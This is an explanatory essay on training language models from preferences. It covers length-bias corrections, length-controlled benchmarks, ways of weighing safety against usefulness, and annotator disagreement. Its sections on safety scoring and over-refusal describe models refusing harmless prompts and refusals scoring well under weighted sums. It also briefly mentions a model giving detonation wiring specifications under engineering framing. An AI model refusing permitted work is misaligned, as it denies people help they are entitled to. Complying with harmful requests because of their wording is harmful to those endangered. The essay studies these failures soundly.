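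Losing 15 points of accuracy to make answers 17% shorter is a poor trade, though this result comes from one small policy and one reward model. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases such as the preference for long answers, and found none that measured confidence in the trained policy's own answers. They also proved that no statistic computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, because the difference appears only in what the new policy writes.

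### Changing the DPO loss

Park and colleagues carried the length penalty over to DPO. If the policy should maximise $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the length in tokens, the derivation of DPO leads to this loss:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\right).$$

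When the preferred response is longer, the last term already accounts for part of the preference, so training changes the model less. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a preferred response 20 tokens longer, the term equals 1, which cuts the size of the first training step by nearly half. This method is called R-DPO.

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, drops the reference policy and scores a response by its average log-probability per token:

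$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - \gamma).$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred response's score should exceed the other's. Dividing by length means that responses of 100 and 300 tokens score the same if their tokens are equally probable on average. Padding can still help, since stock phrases are easy to predict and can raise the average.

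Liu, Bai and colleagues proposed LD-DPO, which keeps DPO's loss but discounts the part of the longer response that extends beyond the shorter one. If the shorter response has $l_p$ tokens, the log-probability of a response with $l$ tokens becomes

$$\log\hat\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{l_p}\log p_i + \alpha\sum_{i=l_p+1}^{l}\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given the text before it, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With responses of 100 and 300 tokens and $\alpha = 0.5$, the last 200 tokens of the longer one count half. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the extra tokens altogether.

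The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The length-controlled win rate is measured against GPT-4 and adjusts for differences in length. Arena-Hard's win rate is not adjusted for length, and its judge tends to score longer answers higher.

| Method | Tokens per answer, AlpacaEval 2 | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench score out of 10 | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
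| Before preference training | 326 | 38.3% | 7.36 | 24.3% |
| DPO | 393 | 40.2% | 7.61 | 27.6% |
| R-DPO | 318 | 41.1% | 7.54 | 27.1% |
| SimPO | 374 | 39.1% | 7.36 | 23.9% |
| LD-DPO | 308 | 44.0% | 7.74 | 28.0% |

Liu, Bai and colleagues report that LD-DPO makes answers 10–40% shorter than DPO does. On AlpacaEval 2, the reduction ranged from 8% to 39% across the six models, and LD-DPO scored higher than DPO on both AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench for all six. The comparison probably favours LD-DPO somewhat, because they tried ten values of $\alpha$ for it and list only one setting for each rival method. The best value for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 0.5. Results were worse at 0, which suggests that the extra text contained some of what annotators liked.

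A newer method approaches length indirectly. Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, drew on a theory from psycholinguistics that people prefer language in which information arrives at an even rate. A token's information is its negative log-probability, so a surprising word carries more of it. Their method, UIDPO, replaces SimPO's score with

$$r(x,y) = \beta\big(\alpha\,U_{\text{global}} - (1-\alpha)\,U_{\text{local}}\big).$$

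$U_{\text{global}}$ is the standard deviation of the token log-probabilities across the response. $U_{\text{local}}$ measures sudden jumps. For each run of three tokens, it adds the first and third log-probabilities, subtracts twice the second, and takes the absolute value. It then averages these values over the response. Log-probabilities of −1, −2 and −3 give 0, because the change is steady, while −1, −3 and −1 give 4. Li and Xu got their best results with $\alpha = 0.25$, which allows the amount of information to vary over a whole response but discourages jumps between neighbouring tokens.

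Nothing in this formula rewards brevity, and UIDPO's answers on Llama-3-8B-Instruct were only about 2% shorter than SimPO's. UIDPO's length-controlled win rate was lower than SimPO's with GPT-4 as judge (49.0% against 51.9%) but higher with a Llama model as judge (63.2% against 60.8%). Li and Xu put the random error at about 2.5 points, so neither method is clearly better. However, a score with no length term can still have a large effect on length. When Li and Xu rewarded only low variation across the whole response, a Mistral model's answers became almost five times as long.

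SimPO did better in the same paper than in the LD-DPO experiments. With better training data and settings, its answers were 7% shorter than DPO's, and its length-controlled win rate was 3.7 points higher. The ranking of these methods evidently depends on how carefully researchers tune each one.

### Always preferring the shorter answer

Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, tested a much cruder rule on mathematics. They used two 1.5-billion-parameter models that write out their reasoning before answering. For each training question, they sampled two responses and labelled the shorter one as preferred, whether or not it was correct. They then trained the models on these pairs with SimPO.

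Output became roughly 30–60% shorter. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, two standard sets of problems, fluctuated during training, but Su and colleagues report no significant decline. Much of the reduction came from wrong responses, which were far longer to begin with. On MATH, they averaged more than 6,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 3,000 for correct responses. Correct responses also became 10–25% shorter.

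The rule probably worked because its labels indirectly favoured correct responses. Wrong responses tended to be longer even among samples for the same question, so the shorter response in a pair was more likely to be right. When Su and colleagues sampled ten responses per question, the shortest was correct for over 60% of questions with either model on either dataset. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, though, the second- or fourth-shortest response was correct most often, which suggests that shortening responses too far would remove necessary steps.

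This is encouraging for mathematics, although NVIDIA's runs with a fixed token limit lost some accuracy on harder problems. It offers little evidence about the drain question, where the one-line answer is no more likely to be correct than the guide. For that question, a rule that always preferred the shorter answer would teach the model only to leave things out.

### Comparing models at equal length

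Evaluations have a version of the same problem, because a model can win comparisons by writing more. The usual remedy is a regression that estimates how much of each win is due to length:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(q + c\,\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is how much longer $A$'s answer is, $c$ is the effect of each extra token, and $q$ is the advantage that remains. The predicted win rate at equal length is $\sigma(q)$. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons with answers that average 200 tokens longer, and the regression finds that $c = 0.002$. Length then accounts for 0.4 of the score gap, which is almost all of it, and the adjusted win rate is about 50%.

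A preference for length does not always distort the result. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) applies this regression to reward models that choose between short moral scenarios. All the models tended to choose the longer scenario, but their accuracy at equal length was within three percentage points of their raw accuracy. The right and wrong options were almost equally long on average (14.4 and 14.7 words), so favouring longer scenarios gave neither much advantage.

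AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a fuller version. A language model compares each answer from model $m$ with an answer from a baseline model $b$, and the regression is

$$P(m \succ b\mid x) = \sigma\!\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\tanh(\Delta/s)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big).$$

The first two terms represent the models' general quality, and the last accounts for the difficulty of prompt $x$. In the middle term, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and tanh flattens out, so a huge difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The benchmark sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted win rate over all prompts. Li and Xu are among the researchers who still use the measure, and they cite a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena.

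Chatbot Arena is a public website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. It ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. In 2024 the site introduced style control, which adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Each difference is measured relative to the two answers' combined total, so 300 tokens against 100 counts the same as 600 against 200. The site later made the adjusted ranking its default. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, also reports accuracy with style controlled.

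These adjustments make it harder for a model to rise in a ranking by padding its answers, but they don't separate padding from useful content. If a model's answers are longer because they are more complete, the regression attributes some of the value of completeness to length, as in the invented dataset. The length coefficient is also an average over judges who may prefer different lengths.

### Does a correction replace one preference with another?

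Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for long answers from their training data. Fein and colleagues tested these models on school mathematics, where an answer can get longer without becoming wrong. For each problem, they created a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (477 words). The first two columns of figures show how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. The last two show the same rates after Fein and colleagues' correction.

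| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Concise, after correction | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

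The older model could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was much longer. The four newer models favour shorter answers. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 25 points when the correct answer was verbose. A language model wrote the longer versions and may have introduced some errors, but the consistent direction of the bias supports the objection that a correction can replace a fixed preference for long answers with a fixed preference for short ones.

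The correction in the last two columns changes the vector $h$ that a reward model uses to represent the text before scoring it. Fein and colleagues averaged these vectors for verbose answers and for concise ones, then scaled the difference between the averages to a unit vector $p$. They removed the component along $p$ from every new vector before the model scored it, giving $h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$. This nearly closed the gap in three of the five models and narrowed it in the other two. They aimed to stop length from changing the score when correctness stays the same, which is a more sensible target than making long and short answers equally common.

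A correction can also look neutral on average but fail on individual prompts. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. Across all AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four newer reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. The within-prompt correlations are the ones that matter for training, because a policy learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

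Even a perfectly calibrated length correction doesn't solve the problem that users want different things. Suppose 60% of people with a blocked drain want the long guide and 40% want the one-line answer, and the reward model has learned this split without bias. It then scores the guide 0.41 higher. If the two answers start out equally probable and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy gives the guide 98% of the time. With a penalty that takes 0.8 points off the guide, it gives the one-line answer 98% of the time instead. A penalty of 0.41 makes the two answers equally likely, but the policy chooses between them at random, so each user has a 50% chance of getting the one they want.

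In this example the uncorrected policy does best, because it gives about 60% of people their preferred answer, compared with 50% for the even split and 40% for the larger penalty. If only 40% had really wanted the guide and length bias had inflated its score, the larger penalty would have been the right choice. To choose the penalty well, a developer has to know how much of the gap is bias. They can't learn that from labels like those in the invented dataset.

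The objection is therefore strong against a fixed penalty on detail that only some users want, but weak against removing padding, which almost nobody wants. LD-DPO and R-DPO both have this limitation because each uses one value of $\alpha$ for a whole dataset. None of these corrections can give two users different answers to the same prompt unless something in the input, such as a length the user has set, indicates which answer each wants.

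## Can safety be traded against usefulness in the same score?

A badly set length penalty wastes some of the reader's time or leaves out some detail. A score that gives safety too little weight against usefulness can favour an answer that may hurt someone, such as the caustic-cleaner tip, which has grades of 10 for usefulness, 2 for safety and 8 for brevity. The table shows the results of combining the grades of all four drain answers in several ways.

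| Answer | Sum | Product | Lowest grade | Sum, if safety is at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long guide | 19 | 144 | 2 | 19 |
| Medium answer | 18 | 200 | 5 | 18 |
| One-line answer | 19 | 144 | 2 | 19 |
| Caustic-cleaner tip | 20 | 160 | 2 | excluded |

### Sums, products and floors

The tip has the highest sum because its usefulness and brevity make up for its poor safety. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe this in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* as a general property of weighted sums, in which a high score on one quality can hide a serious violation on another. Raising the weight on safety to 1.2 would put the guide ahead by 20.6 to 20.4, but a more dangerous answer might need a higher weight. A weight above 20 would give safety absolute priority, but a long and useless answer with a safety grade of 10 would then beat an otherwise perfect answer with a grade of 9.

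Multiplying the grades puts the medium answer first, but the tip still beats the guide and the one-liner, both of which are safe. Multiplication guarantees only that an answer with a zero grade can't win if another answer has no zeros. The ranking by products also depends on where each scale has its zero. If the developer subtracted 2 from every safety grade, the tip's product would fall to 0, while the ranking by sums would stay the same. Scores learned from preference pairs have an arbitrary zero point, so multiplying them makes no sense until something fixes that point.

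Ranking answers by their lowest grade also favours the medium answer. But this rule gives the guide's length as much weight as the tip's risk of burns, so those two answers tie.

A safety floor of 5 removes the tip. As long as at least one answer meets the floor, no answer graded below it can win, however useful. The developer still needs another rule to rank the remaining answers. The floor works like the gate GDPO uses for length, with safety as the condition.

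The assistant could also refuse. "I can't help with that" might score 0 for usefulness, 10 for safety and 10 for brevity. Its total of 20 ties with the tip and beats all three valid answers, and its safety score is well above the floor. Changing only the weight on safety doesn't put a valid answer first. If usefulness and brevity each keep a weight of 1, the tip wins when safety's weight is below 1 and the refusal wins when it is above 1. This is over-refusal, which means declining a request that could have been answered safely, and it scores well here because a refusal is both safe and brief. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would give the refusal 0, and a floor on usefulness would exclude it. Lowering the weight on brevity below about 0.83 would also put the long guide first.

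A single score can enforce a minimum level of safety. For example, a developer could subtract 1,000 points from every answer that falls below it. This weakens Bao and colleagues' objection that scalar rewards let high usefulness make up for low safety. Their stronger objection, which Vamplew and colleagues also raised, is that a single score doesn't show which quality a model sacrificed.

### Letting training set the weight

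*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a design for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that keeps safety and usefulness separate until the policy is trained. Annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt is "How to become a serial killer", for instance, a full and well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

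The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, which gives higher numbers to more harmful responses. Its loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma(c_w-c_l)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_w c_w)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_l c_l),$$

where $c_w$ is the cost of the more harmful response, $c_l$ is the cost of the other, and $s$ is 1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, which gives the scale the meaningful zero that preference pairs can't provide.

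Ideally, the policy would never produce a response with a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee for every possible response, so they limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] + d \le 0.$$

The developer can raise $d$ to make the limit stricter. Training enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, an adjustable weight on cost. The policy learns to maximise $r-\lambda c$. $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under, though never below zero. The developer therefore chooses an acceptable level of harm, which is easier to explain than a weight, and training finds the weight that achieves it.

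At each step, though, the policy still learns from a weighted sum, and a limit on the average cost permits individual violations. Suppose a drain answer's reward is its usefulness plus its brevity, and its cost is 5 minus its safety grade. The tip then has a reward of 18 and a cost of 3, and the refusal has a reward of 10 and a cost of −5. Without a KL penalty, the best policy with an average cost of zero sends the tip five times out of eight and refuses the other three. Its average reward is 15, compared with 11 for always sending the guide. The same thing could happen across prompts, with very safe answers to some offsetting dangerous answers to others.

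Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and repeated the process three times. From the second round on, researchers wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Human evaluators judged the final model both more helpful and more harmless than the original.

Later methods try to strengthen the limit on average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method balances reward against cost during text generation and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

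Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, apply the same idea to any number of objectives and work directly from preferences. Their method, MOPO, maximises how often the policy's responses win on a primary objective, such as helpfulness, while keeping the rate of wins on each secondary objective above a lower bound. If $p(y)$ is the probability that response $y$ wins on the primary objective and $q_k(y)$ is its probability of winning on secondary objective $k$, the solution has the form

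$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{p(y)+\sum_k \lambda_k q_k(y)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The weight $\lambda_k$ rises whenever objective $k$ falls below its bound. Because a finite dataset gives only estimates of these probabilities, MOPO applies the bound to a deliberately pessimistic estimate.

Agnihotri and colleagues note that developers rarely know the right values for the bounds in advance, so the practical version resets each bound at regular intervals to a fraction of what the policy recently achieved. If the fraction is 0.9 and the policy wins on harmlessness 60% of the time, the next bound is 54%. If the policy then falls to 54%, the next bound is 48.6%. This prevents sudden drops but doesn't hold the policy to a fixed standard of safety.

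On a set of assistant prompts, public reward models scored a 7-billion-parameter model trained with MOPO at 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness. Its closest rival, PARM, which takes the user's weights as an input, scored 0.31, 0.17 and 0.23. MOPO had the best helpfulness and humour scores of the multi-objective methods, but not the best harmlessness score. A model trained only for harmlessness scored 0.42 on that objective, but −0.79 for helpfulness and −0.92 for humour.

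### Ranking safe answers above unsafe ones

Developers can also prioritise safety in the preference data. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) combines a helpfulness ranking with a safe-or-unsafe label for each response into one global ranking. Helpful and safe responses come first, followed by unhelpful and safe ones, then unhelpful and unsafe ones. Helpful and unsafe responses come last, because detailed instructions for doing harm are worse than vague ones.

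Their method, BFPO, gives each pair a target, $t$, for how strongly the policy should favour the more helpful response.

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

A negative target teaches the policy to favour the less helpful response. With $y_h$ the more helpful response and $y_l$ the less helpful one, the loss is

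$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{t}{\tau}\right)^{2}.$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that a basic version of this loss is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward $(s+\bar s)(h+\tfrac12)$, where $s$ is the probability that a response is safe, $\bar s$ is the average safety of responses to the prompt, and $h$ is the chance that the response beats another on helpfulness. Although this is a product, the terms added to $s$ and $h$ shift its zeros, so helpfulness can still compensate for a lack of safety. If $\bar s$ is 0.9, an unsafe response that always wins on helpfulness scores 1.35, while a safe one that always loses scores 0.95. For the main experiments, the researchers subtracted 0.5 from every target, which produces the values in the table. This lowers the score of the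 more helpful response and raises that of the less helpful one, so the unsafe response now scores 0.85 and the safe one 1.45. With this adjustment, an unsafe response can't outscore a safe one.

Mistral-7B, a small open model, was trained on 30,000 helpfulness examples and 30,000 safety examples. The table below shows its AlpacaEval 2 score, which measures helpfulness, and how often it responded harmlessly to prompts designed to provoke harmful responses.

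| Training method and data | Helpfulness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 10.99 | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.34 | 96.9% |
| DPO, both kinds of data | 14.71 | 39.7% |
| IPO, both kinds of data | 13.15 | 89.8% |
| BFPO, both kinds of data | 13.33 | 95.2% |

Training DPO on a mix of the two datasets produced the most helpful but least safe model. But IPO, an existing method with a squared loss like BFPO's, came close to BFPO on both helpfulness and safety without the global ranking. Most of BFPO's advantage over DPO may therefore come from the loss, with the ranking adding five or six points to the safety score.

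Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, go back to the strict limit that Dai and colleagues had relaxed, under which no unsafe response is acceptable. They reduce it to a small change in DPO:

1. Give every safe response its usual score and every unsafe response a score of minus infinity. The exact solution for the best policy then assigns unsafe responses a probability of zero.
2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a safe response with such a score always beats an unsafe one. If an annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, swap the labels. If both responses are unsafe, discard the pair. Leave all other pairs unchanged.
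3. Train on the altered pairs with DPO. For pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, subtract a margin $\Delta$ inside the loss, so that training pushes the two further apart.

They prove that the margin doesn't change the best policy. In practice, a very large margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

Kim and colleagues trained models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on about 27,000 pairs from the Safe RLHF project. According to a cost model, between 95.5% and 97.9% of the trained models' responses were harmless. The theoretical figure is 100%, but it applies to the best possible policy, which a model trained on a finite set of pairs only approaches. When the researchers removed pairs with an unsafe winner instead of swapping the winner and loser, the resulting model was far less safe, presumably because it was trained on fewer unsafe responses marked as losers.

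A veto during reinforcement learning also fails to rule out violations, because it makes them less likely but doesn't check what the finished model writes. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to talk to simulated dementia patients. If a judge found a serious safety violation, the conversation lost all credit for good care and received a fixed penalty. Adding this veto to GDPO cut the rate of violations from 7.6% to 2.8%, while the average quality of care fell from 0.74 to 0.72. When the veto was combined with two other changes to the method, violations fell to 2.1% and quality rose to 0.82.

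### Safety scores in Llama 2 and GPT-5

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained two reward models for its open model Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety, each mainly on its own kind of data. The safety model's data included 10% helpfulness examples. Zhang and colleagues report that a response had to reach a threshold safety score before Meta counted its helpfulness score.

OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI's earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want, which made them sensitive to wording. In their example, two prompts asked for the current, battery and wiring needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model gave full specifications when the prompt read like an engineering exercise,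 but refused when it opened with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response with

$$r = h\cdot s,$$

where both scores run from 0 to 1. A response that fully complies with OpenAI's policy has a safety score $s$ of 1, a severe violation has 0, and borderline cases fall in between. The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the response does what the user asked or if it helps indirectly, for example by giving a clear reason for refusing and suggesting a safe alternative. A bare refusal therefore earns little, even though it is perfectly safe.

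OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 states the aim as maximising helpfulness within the limits of the safety policy. The formula is looser, because multiplying helpfulness by safety gives severe violations no reward but means that greater helpfulness can outweigh a mild violation. Suppose a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and a safe, high-level answer scores 0.6. If the full answer is a severe violation, its reward is 0 and the high-level answer ranks higher. If it is a borderline violation with a safety score of 0.7, its reward is 0.7 and it ranks higher. For the drain answers, with each grade divided by ten, the guide's reward is 0.72, the medium answer's 0.40, the tip's 0.20, the one-liner's 0.16 and the refusal's 0. The top-ranked answer is now a valid one, but the tip still ranks above the one-liner.

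Yuan and colleagues tested the two kinds of training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. They trained two versions of a smaller model, meant to differ only in their safety training. Safe-completion training made answers safer when a request had both harmless and harmful uses, and safety stayed about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests. They also report that the remaining failures were less severe and that the model became substantially more helpful. Comparing o3 with GPT-5 gave similar results, though those models differ in many other ways.

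The controlled experiment makes this good evidence, with two reservations. A language model graded the answers against policies much like those that guided training, so the evaluation may miss the same problems as the training scores. The researchers also averaged helpfulness only over safe answers, so the two models' averages cover different prompts whenever one model answers a prompt safely and the other doesn't.

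Other developers prefer to improve refusals without changing which requests a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers refusals towards explanations and constructive suggestions.

### How much over-refusal does safety cost?

A model can satisfy almost any safety rule by refusing to answer. Kim and colleagues' proof assumes that every prompt has a safe response, which they justify by noting that the model can always refuse. Their human evaluation suggests how much less helpful refusals can make a model. Five annotators rated two responses from each model to 100 questions in the safety dataset. Before preference training, the model scored 0.43 for safety and 0.87 for helpfulness. The model trained with SafeDPO scored 0.94 and 0.50, and the one trained with Safe RLHF scored almost the same. Much of this drop in helpfulness is intended, because many of the questions are harmful and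 should not get a helpful answer.

XSTest separates intended refusals from mistaken ones. It contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. Kim and colleagues used it to test several methods, counting partial refusals as refusals.

| Method | Safe prompts refused | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts |
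|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, pairs with unsafe winners removed | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

On XSTest, SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. It gave no harmful responses to the 200 unsafe prompts, while Safe RLHF gave 31. SafeDPO therefore made fewer than one extra refusal for each harmful response it avoided. In real use, harmless requests are far more common. If only 1% of requests were harmful and the rates stayed the same, SafeDPO would refuse about 59 more harmless requests for each harmful response it avoided. The true number is probably much lower, because XSTest's safe prompts were written to look dangerous and ordinary ones rarely do. SafeDPO's perfect score on the 200 unsafe prompts is also compatible with a failure rate of up to about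 1.5%.

Developers can miss over-refusal if they test only on harmful prompts, where refusing always looks good, or on everyday prompts, where nothing triggers a refusal. They also need to decide what counts as a good refusal, which MultiPref's annotators disagreed about.

Some borderline requests call for a clarifying question. Bao and colleagues give the example of a security expert who wants code for analysing vulnerabilities. A model that only weighs usefulness against safety may refuse or comply, when it could first ask whether the expert has permission to test the system. The researchers wrote 91 prompts involving conflicts of this kind, disagreements between groups, or missing information, and tested four models on them. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses recognised the difficulty and handled it appropriately. The researchers designed the prompts to expose such failures, so the result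 doesn't show how often these failures happen in ordinary use.

### When is a floor better than a trade?

The main moral argument for a safety floor is that no amount of usefulness can justify some harms. If an answer would help someone build a biological weapon, its clarity and convenience are not reasons to send it. In a weighted sum they still raise the answer's score, and the developer has to hope that the penalty for harm is always larger. The argument is especially strong when the user benefits and other people suffer the harm, because those people have not agreed to the exchange.

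The argument is weaker for the drain tip, because the person who might be burned is also the person who wants a clear drain, and people reasonably accept small risks for a benefit. Almost any useful advice about ladders, medicines or cooking carries some risk, so a floor that allowed none would rule most of it out. A developer who sets the floor at 5 instead of 7 is still judging how much usefulness to give up for safety, but makes that judgement once for all answers. This makes the judgement easier to inspect and harder for a persuasive answer to get around.

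Floors also depend on classifiers or annotators that make mistakes. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and that 1% of all responses are harmful. Out of 10,000 responses, it flags 95 harmful and 495 harmless ones, so 84% of the responses excluded by the floor are harmless. With a trade, a very useful answer can still score well after a mistaken deduction.

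The size of the penalty also affects how cautious the policy becomes. Suppose a helpful answer to a borderline request scores 0.9 and a refusal with good alternatives scores 0.5. If a flagged answer scores 0, the policy should refuse only when the chance of a flag is above about 44%. If a flagged answer scores −5, it should refuse when the chance is above about 7%. If a flagged answer scores minus infinity, it should refuse when there is any chance of a flag. This may be why a policy trained with a strict floor refuses harmless questions about video games, even though the floor permits answering them.

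A strict safety floor therefore best suits harms so severe that preventing one is worth many mistaken refusals. For milder risks, trading safety against usefulness usually makes more sense, provided that the developer measures both harmful answers and mistaken refusals, and doesn't rely on an average that lets very safe answers offset dangerous ones.

In many cases the policy can also search for a better answer. Adding a line about gloves and ventilation to the caustic-cleaner tip might raise its safety grade from 2 to 7 and lower its brevity from 8 to 6. The tip would then have a sum of 23 and a product of 420, and would rank first under every rule in the opening table. Training can reward such an answer only if the policy produces it, and a model that has learned to refuse whenever a chemical comes up may never do so.

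## Whose preference does the single score represent?

Developers usually set the safety floor themselves, but a reward model learns mostly from the people who label preference pairs, and they often disagree. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for this disagreement because it assumes that one set of scores underlies every choice. When labellers' preferences differ, training in effect combines them through a voting rule that has some surprising consequences.

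### A vote with three answers

Suppose 55% of people with a blocked drain prefer the short answer, then the medium one, then the long one. The other 45% prefer the medium answer, then the long one, then the short one. If annotators are a representative sample of these people and make no mistakes, each answer wins the following share of its comparisons.

| Answer | Against short | Against medium | Against long | Total |
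|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Medium | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Long | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

The short answer beats both of the others, but if each pair is compared equally often, the medium answer wins the most comparisons overall because everyone prefers it to the long one. A Bradley–Terry model trained on these comparisons therefore ranks the medium answer first. Its best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for medium, 0 for short and −0.99 for long, so it predicts that medium beats short 63% of the time, but the real figure is 45%. If the three answers start out equally probable and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy gives the medium answer more than 99% of the time.

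Without the long answer in the dataset, short beats medium by 55 to 45, and a model trained the same way gives the short answer 88% of the time. So how two valid answers rank depends on whether the developer also sampled a third, even though nobody likes the third one best. If short and medium appear equally often, medium ranks first once the long answer makes up more than 10% of the sampled responses.

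Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their total wins when every pair is equally common. Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count. At the best fit, each answer's total predicted wins equals its total actual wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score.

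Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that the result also holds for DPO. If some answers appear more often than others, an answer's rank depends on its average win rate against the mix of answers in the dataset. They examined 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimating how much different groups liked each option. Changing how often the options were compared with one another could alter the Borda order for 20% of the questions and the top option for 9%. This suggests that the problem isn't confined to invented examples, although survey options are not chatbot answers.

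The medium answer may well be a good choice here, since nobody likes it least, whereas 45% of people like the short answer least. But the Borda count can also favour an answer that few people want much. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one group gives long summaries 4 points, an equally large group gives short ones 4 points, and a third group slightly prefers medium ones. Everyone gives medium summaries 1 point. Medium summaries come first in the Borda count, even though long and short ones each have a higher average of 1.33 points. Medium summaries win only about 50.3% of the votes against each of the others, so this would have a large effect only if the KL penalty were very weak.

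Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can also reward annotators for misreporting their preferences. In the drain example, if about two thirds of the people who like the short answer best said they liked the medium one least, the short answer would win. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but people who vote on answers in a product they use might have one.

### Information missing from the labels

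Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but isn't in the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is usually hidden context, and so is the water on the kitchen floor.

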